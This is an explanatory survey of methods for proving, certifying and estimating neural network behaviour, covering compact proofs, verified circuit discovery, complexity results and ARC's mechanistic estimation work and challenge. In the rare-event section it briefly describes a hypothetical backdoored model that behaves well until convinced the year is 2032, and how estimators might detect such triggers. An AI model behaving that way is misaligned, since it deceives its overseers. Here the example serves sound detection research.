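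Gross began the project because he wanted proofs about neural networks. When these turned out to be hard to get, he came to see proofs mainly as a way to grade explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) likewise presents compact proofs as a way to score any mechanistic explanation, however researchers found it. A tighter bound indicates a more accurate explanation, and a proof that takes less compute to check indicates a simpler one.

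Gross told Filan that current interpretability work does very badly by that standard. He thinks the field is good at discovering how networks do interesting things but nowhere near able to show that a network will never do something. He compares the second task to explaining how a person grows and also showing that nothing in the body acts like any known poison.

In the same March 2025 interview, Gross described a plan to apply the method to language models using crosscoders. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that reads the activity of all a model's layers at once, so its features can describe the whole computation. The proof would first calculate how well the model would predict text if the crosscoder's description were perfect. It would then bound the difference between that description and each real input, and how much this difference could grow through the network. Finally, it would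 bound how much the features affect one another.

Working through features would save effort only if there were far fewer of them than inputs. The number of model runs needed to check every pair of features is roughly the square of the number of features, so 10,000 features would need around 100 million runs. Gross said he hadn't calculated whether this would take less compute than brute force. He also expected the final bounds to be vacuous unless there were nearly as many features as data points. The project, then four weeks old, aimed to use the sizes of the interaction terms to find where a crosscoder's account of the model is incomplete.

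### Finding a proof and checking it

A proof is compact if it is quick to check, however long it took to find. Compactness doesn't count the time people spend studying a network or the computation they use to train a crosscoder. AI systems can reduce both a great deal. GPT-6's record on gaps between primes shows that they can already find hard mathematical proofs. Proofs for software verification are easier but more tedious, often taking 10 to 100 lines for each line of code, and Gross thought in early 2025 that the best models could nearly write them.

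An AI system could also find a much shorter proof than anyone has found so far. The argument about simpler sequences cut the work for the four-number task by a factor of millions, and it holds for any weights, so nobody has to prove it again for each model. Similar arguments may exist for other kinds of network.

But the model, the statement and the rules of proof determine how short a proof can be, however good the system searching for it. If the shortest proof that a model is 99% accurate takes 2⁴⁰ operations, a better system might find it sooner but couldn't reduce it to 2³⁰. Nobody knows the minimum even for the four-number task, since the 102 strategies show only what is achievable. Gross suspects that no proof could close much of the remaining gap. If the errors in a network cancel only by luck, there may be no quicker way to confirm that they do than to run the whole calculation.

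Some of the time needed to check proofs is easier to remove. In his doctoral work on proof assistants, programs that check formal proofs, Gross calculated that one proof would take more than 4 million years to verify. He blames this almost entirely on inefficient software.

Other computations are harder to avoid. Random vectors with many dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so the signals they carry barely interfere. To prove this for a particular set, a program has to calculate the dot product of every pair, which is zero when the two vectors are exactly perpendicular. Gross said that doing this faster would mean solving open problems in theoretical computer science, unless someone chose the vectors systematically.

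Calculating all the dot products is a matrix multiplication. For 10,000 vectors with 10,000 dimensions each, the schoolbook method takes about 10¹² operations. Gross aims for a proof in which the number of operations grows only in proportion to the number of parameters, which here would mean about 10⁸. Faster matrix multiplication narrows this gap, but it doesn't help with the nonlinear functions between matrices.

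### Whether proofs can scale

Gross said in 2025 that he had not yet come across anything that looked like a fundamental obstacle to scaling up proofs, but he had in mind networks that developers are willing to change, for example by training them to have less noise. For large models as companies deploy them, he expects no useful proofs beyond running the model on the inputs and merging a few that are nearly identical. On those models he largely agrees with ARC, which calls provable guarantees for large networks "unworkable as a long-term goal".

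Changing the model may not be simple either. Some leftover terms have no effect on any input, and training could push them towards zero. Others come from circuits that are important on different inputs, so removing them would damage the model. For these, Gross thinks developers would have to rearrange the network so that its structure systematically prevents interference between signals that now only happen not to interfere.

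Gross and ARC disagree about what a loose bound means. Gross and colleagues argue that it is hard to prove things about networks because it is hard to understand them, so bounds should improve as interpretability does. ARC thinks proof is too strict a standard, because people can understand a mechanism well and still be unable to prove that nothing else interferes with it.

The evidence from small models supports both views to some extent. On the permutation task, a better explanation turned useless bounds into good ones. In the four-number models, the researchers already understood how attention worked, but the small errors left unexplained still ruined the bounds that took the least compute. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, understandable reason why such errors fail to build up across layers. If so, ARC is right about those errors, and more interpretability research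 won't make it possible to bound them with little compute.

In most high-stakes settings where people need a guarantee, Gross would prefer to have a large model write a smaller program to do the job and to prove that program correct, rather than prove things about the model itself.

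## Circuit discovery with formal guarantees, and what they cover

Proving something about a small neighbourhood of inputs is much easier than proving it about a whole task. Hadad and colleagues use this to find circuits whose outputs provably stay within a set distance of the model's on every input close to a few chosen images. Near those images, this guarantee rules out the kind of failure that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso found in 2024, where circuits with good average scores did very badly on particular inputs. Gross and colleagues instead prove a lower bound on a model's accuracy over all inputs.

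### Input-robust and patching-robust circuits

Let f_G be the full network, f_C the circuit, and α the values that replace the activity of everything outside the circuit. The circuit is input-robust if

‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ for every input z in Z,

where Z is a region around the chosen images and δ is a tolerance. In words, the circuit's output stays within δ of the model's throughout the region, with the ablation values held fixed. In the experiments, Z contains every image in which no pixel differs by more than ε from the same pixel in one of the chosen images. Nobody could test such a region image by image. A handwritten digit from the MNIST dataset has 784 pixels, and raising, lowering or leaving each one already gives 3⁷⁸⁴ images, or about 10³⁷⁴.

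A patching-robust circuit has to pass a different test, in which the image x stays fixed and the ablation values vary:

‖f_C(x | α) − f_G(x)‖ ≤ δ for every α in H(Z).

H(Z) is the set of values that components outside the circuit can take when the full network runs on an input in Z. This amounts to resample ablation with every image in Z as a possible source.

The patching test removes some of the arbitrariness that Miller and colleagues found in ablation scores, but it is weak when the region is small, because the replacement values then come from images almost identical to x and remove little information. If the region shrank to x alone, a circuit with no components would pass, because every replacement would equal the original activity. In one run that combined the two tests, the search returned an empty circuit, which Hadad and colleagues left out of their results.

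### Stacking the circuit beside the network

A neural network verifier is a program that takes one network, a region of inputs and a description of unacceptable outputs. It tries to prove that no input in the region produces an unacceptable output, or to find one that does. Checking that a circuit agrees with the full network involves two networks, so Hadad and colleagues combine them into one by placing a copy of the circuit beside the full network and connecting both to the same input. The combined output is unacceptable if the circuit's output and the full network's output differ by more than δ.

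Analyzing the model and the circuit on a shared input avoids the loose bounds that Gross and colleagues got when they bounded parts of a calculation separately. Suppose the model's score is 10x and the circuit's is 10x + 0.5, with x anywhere from 0 to 1. Separate bounds allow a difference of up to 10.5, but a verifier that tracks both scores as functions of the same x can prove that the difference is always 0.5.

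For patching-robustness, the circuit half receives the fixed image, while the full-network half receives a varying image from the region and passes its activations to the ablated parts of the circuit. A three-part version checks both kinds of robustness at once.

The verifier in these experiments, α,β-CROWN, encloses each nonlinear function between straight lines and uses them to calculate a range for the output. If the range is too wide to settle the question, it splits the problem into cases and bounds each one. Splitting can take a long time, so the researchers limited it to 45 seconds for most checks.

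### Greedy search and four grades of minimality

The search starts with the full network, which trivially meets the definition, and goes through the components from the last layer to the first. It removes a component if the verifier can prove that the remaining circuit still meets the definition, and otherwise keeps it. The final circuit is therefore guaranteed to meet the definition.

That circuit may still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues distinguish four grades of minimality and illustrate them with a network that has two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes. Node v₁ copies x₂, v₂ and v₃ each copy x₁, v₄ and v₅ each compute x₁ XOR x₂, and v₆ is always 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six nodes, which equals x₂ because the duplicates cancel. A circuit is faithful here if the XOR of its nodes equals x₂ for all four possible inputs.

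| Grade | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some particular component breaks the circuit | All six nodes: v₁ is essential but v₆ is not |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | v₁, v₂, v₃ |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | v₂, v₄ |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit in the network is smaller | v₁ |

The circuit of v₁, v₂ and v₃ is only locally minimal because v₂ and v₃ cancel, so one can remove them together but not separately. Hadad and colleagues use the first five nodes as an example of a quasi-minimal circuit, but removing any one of those nodes changes the output, so that circuit is also locally minimal. The full network is a clearer example of quasi-minimality.

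The circuits {v₁} and {v₂, v₄} share no nodes, yet both match the network on every input. One copies x₂ and the other reconstructs it from x₁. A guarantee of agreement on all inputs therefore doesn't identify a single mechanism, even in a six-node network. Weaker tests have a similar problem. Niels and Iván point out in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* that a circuit can pass Wang and colleagues' tests for being faithful, complete and minimal even when a smaller circuit also passes them.

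Stronger minimality guarantees take more verification. In a network with 72 components, a binary search needs about 7 checks to find a quasi-minimal circuit, while one greedy pass needs 72. Repeating the pass until no more components can be removed guarantees local minimality, but may take up to 2,628 checks.

One greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. The XOR network lacks this property, since v₁ is faithful alone but not together with v₂. Hadad and colleagues prove that the property holds if a circuit must be both input-robust and patching-robust, the patching region includes the input region, and any mixture of activity from two inputs in the patching region could also be produced by a single input in that region. The last condition is hard to meet, because the activity in one layer of a network normally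 depends on the activity in the layer before.

When the property holds, one can also search for the smallest circuit. A blocking set is a group of components whose removal breaks the full network, so every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of each blocking set. The smallest selection of components that includes a member of every blocking set found so far gives a lower limit on circuit size. In a test on 50 MNIST images, searching for blocking sets of up to three components took thousands of verifier checks per image. Some of the greedy circuits were as small as the limit allowed.

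### What the verifier certified

The experiments used four small vision models, which classify handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and German traffic signs (GTSRB), or steer an aircraft along a taxiway (TaxiNet). A component is a neuron in the MNIST model and a convolutional filter in the others. Hadad and colleagues found each circuit from three images and compared their method with a baseline that ran the same greedy search but tested only those three images. Both methods used zero ablation. The sizes and times are averages over at least 100 circuits per model.

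| Model | Components | Largest pixel change, ε | Ordinary circuits that were robust | Ordinary size | Certified size | Time to certify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 0.015 | 46.5% | 16.5 | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 34 | 0.01 | 19.2% | 12.6 | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 48 | 0.001 | 27.6% | 28.9 | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 0.005 | 9.5% | 5.8 | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

(Hadad and colleagues sometimes give the MNIST total as 31, but its layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34.)

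All the certified circuits were guaranteed to be robust because the search removed components only when the verifier approved. The ordinary search took less than a third of a second per circuit. It is a weak baseline because it didn't test any perturbed images. A search that also tested a few adversarial perturbations might have done better without any proof. Still, most circuits from the ordinary search failed on images that a person could hardly tell from the originals, and the certified circuits had only 0.7 to 3.3 more components on average, depending on the model.

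One CIFAR-10 example suggests what the extra components do. In an altered picture of a bird, much of the alteration was below the bird. The certified circuit had one first-layer filter that the ordinary circuit lacked, and no other first-layer filter in either circuit responded strongly and positively to that area. This is a single picture, but it fits the idea that components outside a circuit may matter only on unusual inputs.

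The certificates cover less of the output than the formulas suggest. For the three classifiers, the researchers bounded only the score of the correct class, with a tolerance of 2 for MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 5 for GTSRB. A circuit could meet this condition and still predict a different class from the model, because the condition doesn't limit the other scores. When the researchers required all ten MNIST scores to stay within 4 of the model's, the certified circuits needed an average of 28.1 of the 34 neurons.

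Widening the region has a similar effect. With ε at 0.005, certified MNIST circuits averaged 14.5 neurons. At 0.05 they averaged 28.8 and took 28 minutes each, while none of the ordinary circuits passed. Circuits of that size hardly simplify the model, even though 0.05 is only a twentieth of the range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

In the patching tests, between 33% and 63% of circuits found with zero or mean ablation were robust, depending on the model. These figures exclude checks that timed out, which made up 31% of checks for CIFAR-10. The reported figure for zero ablation on that model is 46.4%, but the true share could therefore be anywhere from 32% to 63%. The certified CIFAR-10 circuits kept an average of 65.6 of the 72 filters, so they explain little about which parts of the model matter.

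### Certifying the search instead of the circuit

Anani and colleagues' procedure, Certified Circuits, instead offers a guarantee meant to ensure that the search returns the same circuit when somebody edits the dataset used to find it. The procedure treats the search algorithm as a black box and needs no verifier, so it works on much larger models. They applied it to ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, standard image classifiers, using 100 ImageNet classes.

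For each class, the procedure makes 1,000 random subsamples of the images by deleting each image with probability 0.6. It runs the search on every subsample and counts how often the search includes each neuron. It adds a neuron to the certified circuit if the counts show, with 99.9% confidence, that the neuron's true inclusion rate is above 95%. It rejects a neuron if the rate is below 5% and abstains in between. Neurons on which it abstains are also left out of the circuit.

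The guarantee follows from the deletions. If somebody replaces one image, the change makes no difference to the 60% of subsamples that omit it. It can therefore alter a neuron's inclusion rate by at most 40 percentage points, and a neuron above 95% stays above 55%, which is still a majority. With two replacements, only 36% of subsamples omit both, so the rate could fall from 95% to 31%. The general formula for the number of edits that the certificate tolerates is

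r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋,

where p is the deletion probability and τ is the required inclusion rate. With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the certificates in the experiments cover a single edit. Anani and colleagues suggest five edits as a meaningful target. At the same τ, that would mean deleting about 89% of the images each time, and many searches would have too little data left to work with.

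Even for one edit, the argument shows only that most subsamples would still include the neuron. The share that include it could drop from 96% to 56%, and the procedure would then abstain if someone reran it on the edited dataset. Anani and colleagues state the result more strongly, as a guarantee that the certified circuit doesn't change.

They tested each circuit by setting everything outside it to zero and measuring accuracy on images of the circuit's own class. The results below are for ResNet-101, with neurons selected by how much they contributed to the answer. The last three rows use images that differ from the ones used to find the circuits.

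| Test images | Full model | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81% | 86% | 96% |
| ImageNet-O (unfamiliar categories) | 81% | 93% | 98% |
| OOD-CV (new backgrounds and contexts) | 20% | 74% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A (naturally difficult images) | 9% | 62% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, containing 34% of the neurons on ImageNet compared with 70% for the ordinary ones. When the researchers repeated the search on shifted images, the certified circuits generally overlapped more with their originals than the ordinary ones did.

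These are good results for classification, but they are poor evidence that the circuits describe the model. On ImageNet-A, the model is right 9% of the time, while the circuits meant to explain it are right 94% of the time. Each circuit was given only images of its own class, so a circuit that always output "dog" would score 100% on dogs. On ImageNet images of other classes, the certified circuits' accuracy was 1%, compared with 67% for the ordinary circuits. Anani and colleagues take this as a sign that the circuits isolate one concept, but one would expect the same result from circuits that nearly always output their own class.

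### Inputs outside the region, and text

A circuit certified by Hadad and colleagues' method has no guarantee for a fourth image of the same digit. Two people's handwritten sevens differ in many pixels by nearly the full range from black to white, far more than 0.01. The certificate from Anani and colleagues' method concerns the choice of components, so it doesn't cover any particular input.

Neither group tested language models. Anani and colleagues leave these for future work, and their method could in principle run on them, though it would require about a thousand circuit searches. Language models are harder for verifiers to handle. According to Hadad and colleagues, current verifiers can handle networks with millions of parameters, but transformers remain a major challenge. GPT-2 small has 124 million parameters, and the stacked version would be larger.

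Text also has no simple equivalent of a small ball around an image. Brightening a pixel slightly gives another valid image that looks the same, but no token lies 1% of the way from "Mary" to "John". One could draw the ball around the list of numbers that the model uses to represent each token, but nearly every point in a small ball would correspond to no text, and the ball would probably contain no other token.

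A region could instead be defined by the number of edits to a sentence, but such regions grow quickly. The sentence about Mary and John from the indirect-object task has about 14 tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 700,000 ways to replace one token and more than 200 billion ways to replace two. Nainani and colleagues changed how the circuit behaved by inserting three words, and there are about 10¹⁷ ways to insert three tokens. Edit distance is also a poor measure of meaning. Inserting "not" can reverse a request, while a paraphrase may change every word.

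Anani and colleagues adapted a deletion method designed for classifying sequences. The method certifies that a limited number of edits won't change a prediction, but the guarantee applies to a majority vote over many shortened copies of the input, which is a different system from the original model. Deleting 60% of the tokens from the sentence about Mary and John would leave five or six, usually too few to show who gave what to whom.

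The circuit may be unnecessary for a claim that a model never produces some output. A verifier that can handle the model and circuit together could probably check the model alone for that output over the same region. The certificate's main value is to show that a simplified description of the model is accurate in that region.

### How hard circuit discovery is

Faster verifiers would help, but some of the difficulty comes from the questions themselves. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, analyse many versions of circuit discovery for networks made only of MLP layers. They treat each neuron as a component and require the circuit's output to equal the model's exactly.

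The simplest version of the problem is to decide whether a network has a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the right output on one known input. This is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed circuit quickly by running it, but no method can find one quickly in every case unless P = NP.

The proof converts the problem of finding a clique, a set of k points in a graph that are all connected to one another, into the problem of finding a small circuit. It uses a network with one neuron for each point and one for each connection, where a connection neuron is active only if the neurons for both its endpoints are present. For k = 3, the output is 1 only if at least three connection neurons are active. A circuit of eight neurons (three points, three connections, the input and the output) therefore works only if the graph contains three mutually connected points. A fast method for finding small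 circuits would also find cliques quickly. The network has only four layers, so keeping models shallow doesn't remove the difficulty.

If the circuit has to match the model on every input, the problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most theorists believe is harder than NP. Even checking a proposed circuit may then be slow, because it means ruling out a disagreement on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty partly explains why circuits that look faithful on a dataset often fail on other inputs.

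| Problem | Result | Intractable if |
|---|---|---|
| Find a small circuit that matches the model on one input | NP-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Find a small circuit that matches it on every input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | P ≠ NP |
| Either of these, when quantities such as depth and circuit size are small | W[1]-hard | FPT ≠ W[1] |
| Verify a ReLU network exactly over a region | NP-hard | P ≠ NP |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit for one input | Polynomial time | (tractable) |

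FPT contains the problems a computer can solve efficiently when a chosen quantity, such as circuit size, is small. W[1]-hard problems are thought to be outside FPT.

The last row partly explains why existing methods succeed. An algorithm that removes components one at a time is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, which may include many unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether finding a quasi-minimal circuit for every input is tractable.

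All the hardness results concern the worst case over possible networks. Trained networks might have structure that makes their circuits easier to find, although Adolfi and colleagues think the experimental evidence so far is against this. Programs for solving other NP-complete problems often work well in practice, and Hadad and colleagues use one such program to select components from their blocking sets.

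None of the results in the table assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which OpenAI refuted in October 2026. The hypothesis was that 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about satisfying logical formulas, takes at least 2^(cn) time for n variables and some constant c > 0. According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the new algorithm solves it in 2^(O(n log log n/√log n)) time, multiplied by a polynomial. This bound grows more slowly than 2^(cn) but much faster than any polynomial, so P ≠ NP could still be true and the NP-hardness results stand.

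The W[1] results lose some support. The hypothesis implied that FPT and W[1] are different. Nobody has disproved this, but researchers now have to assume it separately. The hypothesis also implied that the time needed to find a clique of k points has an exponent that grows in proportion to k. Specific lower bounds of this kind on running time, for circuits or for verification, are no longer justified if they relied on the hypothesis.

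The refutation won't make verifiers faster in practice. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated from the algorithm's settings that it does an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. That includes every formula that would fit in a computer's memory.

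## How well mechanistic estimates work so far

ARC gives up the certainty of proofs and verifiers, hoping that mechanistic estimates will work on much larger models. By the end of 2026, ARC and others had tried such estimates on tiny trained networks and on networks with millions of random weights.

### The smaller of two numbers

The Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) contains models with 8 to 1,408 parameters that each perform one simple task. ARC defines explaining such a model as deducing its accuracy from its weights, ideally at least as precisely as sampling would with the same amount of computation. ARC also scores the explanation by its total surprise in bits.

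ARC has spent longest on models that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. In the smallest version the list has two numbers, so the answer is the position of the smaller one. The model reads the numbers in turn and has two neurons, whose values h it updates after each number x:

h ← ReLU(Ah + bx)

After the last number, it converts h into a score for each position. The update uses six weights and the scoring step uses four.

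ARC found weights that make this work perfectly. After the model reads the second number, one neuron holds the second number minus the first, and the other holds the first minus the second, with negative results replaced by zero. For 3 and 5, the neurons hold 2 and 0, which give a score of 2 for the first position and −2 for the second, so the model correctly picks the first.

The trained model uses nearly the same method, but its weights don't balance exactly. Since ReLU either passes a value through or replaces it with zero, the plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges. Within each wedge, the difference between the two scores is a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where a₀ and a₁ are fixed positive coefficients. In four of the wedges, the coefficients can differ a lot without causing a mistake. The other two contain the line x₀ = x₁. There the coefficients differ by about 1 part in 2¹¹ (2,048), so the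 boundary where the model switches its answer lies slightly to one side of that line.

The inputs follow a normal distribution that makes every direction in the plane equally likely. The error rate is therefore the angle between the true line and the model's, divided by a full turn. That angle is about 1/2,048 of a radian, and a full turn is 2π radians, so the rate is about 1 error in 13,000, very close to what ARC measured. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to estimate the rate as closely.

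ARC counts 40 bits of surprise in this explanation:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and whether each of the four weights in A is larger than 1 in size;
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four easy wedges;
- 22 bits for the near-equality of the coefficients in the other two wedges, at 11 bits each.

ARC thinks this total plausibly matches the amount of optimisation behind the model, since training probably had to make those coefficients nearly equal. It therefore considers the model fully understood. ARC judged this match rather than measuring it, but the predicted error rate is a good result on its own.

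### From 32 parameters to 432

Checking the regions one by one works for this model because it has only six. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the same approach soon takes more computation than sampling and produces an explanation with more bits than the weights.

ARC next studied a model with 32 parameters that finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks, and its estimates were about as efficient as sampling. ARC thinks it more or less understands this model, though it is less sure than for the smaller one. It understood the model's method well enough to build an improved version by hand, which is right 99.99% of the time.

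The third model has 432 parameters and 16 neurons. It reads ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. Here ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable function. Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest exceeds it. After the model reads 3 and then 9, for example, they hold about 3 and 6. If the next number is 7, they change to 9 and 0. Neuron 7 holds how far the latest number is below the maximum, and neurons 1 and 6 hold the same difference for a maximum that leaves out one earlier number.

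For this task, it helps to calculate the maximum after leaving out one number. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 9 gives a maximum of 7, which is the second-largest number. ARC built a 22-neuron model that calculates all ten such maxima and is right 99% of the time.

ARC considers this incomplete because it doesn't lead to a good estimate of the trained model's accuracy, though it would be a success by the usual standards of circuit research. Most of the other 11 neurons have dense connections that ARC couldn't untangle. The descriptions of the five neurons are also approximate, and the errors matter more as the neurons get more complex. Knowing a method that works 99% of the time doesn't explain why the trained model fails on 4.7% of lists.

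The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has challenged other researchers to estimate this model's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does, and says that success would be a major breakthrough. Because one estimate could be close by luck, ARC suggests testing a method on many copies of the model with noise added to the weights. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, from June 2026, still calls estimation for trained networks difficult "even for tiny models", which suggests that nobody had met the challenge by then.

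### Cumulant propagation

ARC has made more progress on untrained networks. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm for MLPs with random weights. Given a network's weights, the algorithm estimates the network's average output over normally distributed inputs without running the network.

The algorithm, cumulant propagation, carries a description of the inputs through the network one layer at a time. At the start, each input has mean 0 and variance 1. A neuron in the first layer multiplies the inputs by its weights and adds them up, so its total has mean 0 and a variance of about 2. ReLU replaces the negative half of this distribution with zero, which leaves a mean of about 0.56 and a variance of about 0.68. The algorithm multiplies these means by the actual weights of the next layer, works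 out the new variances, treats each new total as normally distributed and applies ReLU again, repeating these steps until it reaches the output.

This simple version is approximate because the totals are not exactly normal and different neurons are slightly correlated. Quantities called cumulants describe both effects. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and the covariances between pairs of neurons. The third-order and higher ones are all zero for a normal distribution, so they measure how a distribution differs from a normal one.

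In a wide network, each neuron adds up many small random terms, so the higher cumulants are small and leaving them out adds little error. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network of width n, its squared error is roughly proportional to 1/nᴷ. At width 256, each extra order should eventually reduce the squared error by a factor of about 256. However, there are 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants. The best versions of the algorithm store them in a factored form, which reduces computation by a factor of n.

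When Wu and colleagues removed two related corrections, the algorithm could no longer compete with sampling. One of these corrections separately handles terms in which the same neuron appears more than once. The covariance between two different neurons is only about 1/√n in a network of width n, or 1/16 at width 256, so the algorithm can safely drop terms that contain high powers of it. But a neuron's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider. If the algorithm drops those terms too, its error stops falling with width.

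Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach a mean squared error of ε² on a network of width n. The best version of the algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², so it is faster by a factor of n. The proof covers networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, and it requires ε² to be at most about 1/n². It bounds the error averaged over random weights, so it doesn't guarantee a good estimate for every network.

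The experiments used ReLU, which isn't a polynomial. At width 256 with four hidden layers, the algorithm in some cases matched sampling's error with less than 1/100 of the operations, according to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. But it often took longer to run than sampling. Wu and colleagues found that a small share of the operations takes up most of the running time, and they expect better code to fix this.

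### Estimating rare events

Wu and colleagues also tested the algorithm on rare events. They replaced the network's last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 if a neuron's value is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of exceeding 3. The third-order algorithm used about as much computation as 5,695 sampled runs. With that budget, sampling is worse than guessing zero for probabilities below about 1 in 5,695. The algorithm's relative error was under 30% for probabilities 100 times lower, around 1 in 570,000. It did better than every alternative tested for probabilities down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

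This is good evidence that someone can use a network's weights to estimate the probability of an event that a feasible number of samples would miss. But these events are the extreme end of a smooth distribution, and the algorithm can reach them by extending its description of ordinary outputs. A backdoor might have no connection to ordinary outputs, and random weights almost certainly don't contain one.

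Gabriel Wu and Hilton tried rare-event estimation on trained language models in 2024, with less encouraging results. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton describes tests on transformers with one to four layers. The inputs were sequences of independently drawn random tokens, and the rare event was the model ranking a particular token, such as "tree", as its top prediction. The probability of this event was between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method was allowed about 100,000 runs, and the researchers used a billion runs to find the true probabilities.

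The best white-box method tested split the model's internal activity just before the output into two parts. It treated the parts as independent and combined the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample, so 1,000 samples would give a million combinations. This did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling, a black-box method that makes the event more common and corrects for the change afterwards. For example, if a word that triggers the event normally appears in one input in a million, the tester might put it in one input in ten and then divide the measured rate by 100,000.

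The comparison is weak evidence about what a method that analysed the whole network could do, because the white-box method used only the end of the network. The black-box methods used gradients, which also depend on the weights, and Hilton calls the division between white-box and black-box methods somewhat arbitrary.

Importance sampling also needs a way to find inputs that cause the event. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it is convinced that the year is 2032. A capable model might notice inconsistencies in forged newspapers, so testers might never convince it. They could instead randomise details they can't predict, such as the president's name. An estimator that found the neurons checking these details could then combine their probabilities, as in ARC's example of three independent conditions, without anyone producing a convincing input. No method in the 2024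 tests could do this.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026 ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd launched a public contest based on the random-network problem. Contestants write a program that takes the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates its average final-layer activity within a compute limit. The score depends on the squared error and the computation used. Contestants may use any method, including sampling, although ARC strongly expects that the best possible method does not use sampling.

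The networks in Phase 1 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge were 256 neurons wide and 32 layers deep. The best methods tended to be variations of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). One of them, described in skye_nygaard's *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (2026), scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so only the input's direction needs testing. The entry ran the network on a fixed, evenly spread set of directions instead of random ones.

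Cumulant propagation did badly because its errors, unlike those of sampling, build up with depth. An error in the estimated means passes to the next layer at nearly its full size, and each of the 32 layers adds to it. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)ᴷ, where L is the number of hidden layers. For the third-order algorithm (K = 3), doubling the depth would multiply this bound by 8. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a contestant's survey of the published methods, reports that the error grew by factors of 3.1, 7.9 and 11.8 over successive doublings.

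Some contestants improved the mechanistic methods. In the closing update to the survey, jamesrahenry (2026) describes an estimator that adds a compressed form of the fourth-order cumulants. Its error was 77% lower than the third-order algorithm's, but still about eight times that of a sampling-like method that used evenly spread directions. The survey covers only published methods, so it omits those of the contestants with the best scores, who had published nothing.

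For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks four times wider and half as deep, partly to make cumulant-based methods more competitive. The third-order algorithm from ARC's paper would have needed 3.7 times the computation budget. *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, describes a version that uses about a quarter of the budget and scores about 200 times better than pure sampling. Claude wrote all of the code under 504aldo's direction. The entry was around tenth in the public standings in September, but the organisers planned to decide the prizes by running the programs on new networks.

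The ratio of depth to width explains much of the difference between the two phases:

| Width | Layers | Layers ÷ width | Cumulant methods compared with sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2 | 1/128 | About 1,000 times better |
| 256 | 4 | 1/64 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 1,024 | 16 | 1/64 | About 200 times better (Phase 2 entry) |
| 256 | 8 | 1/32 | Worse at the fourth order |
| 256 | 32 | 1/8 | Worse than the best sampling methods (Phase 1) |

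The third-order error should be about 512 times smaller in Phase 2 than in Phase 1, because the ratio is eight times smaller and the formula cubes it. The Phase 2 result therefore supports ARC's theory, but ARC still doesn't know how to match sampling on random networks when depth grows in proportion to width.

### What trained models would require

For real language models, depth may be a smaller obstacle than training, which creates structure that cumulant propagation assumes is absent. GPT-2 small has 12 layers and a width of 768, which is also a depth-to-width ratio of 1/64, though a transformer's layers are more complicated than an MLP's. Mechanistic estimates have worked well on large random networks, but on trained networks only when they were tiny, so we can't yet infer much about frontier models, which are both large and trained. In 2025, ARC also reported progress towards matching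 sampling on trained two-layer networks, but these are still much simpler than a language model.

An estimator that tracks only pairs of neurons can miss structure that involves three. Suppose b and c are independent, each equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a = bc. Every pair of these values is uncorrelated, so an estimator that tracks only means and covariances would treat all three as independent. It would put the chance that they all equal +1 at 1/8, but the true chance is 1/4.

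Tracking third-order cumulants would catch this case, but training could create similar relationships among ten or a hundred neurons. No algorithm could track every group of that size. ARC therefore wants to give the estimator "advice" that identifies the important relationships, and to update this advice after each training step. ARC compares the plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the base case and updating the advice is the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder.

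In one proposal, the advice describes a more structured distribution from which the trained weights could plausibly have come, and the estimator treats whatever the description leaves out as random. ARC doesn't think this works quite as stated. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, hopes to obtain the advice, whatever form it takes, by monitoring training for new structure.

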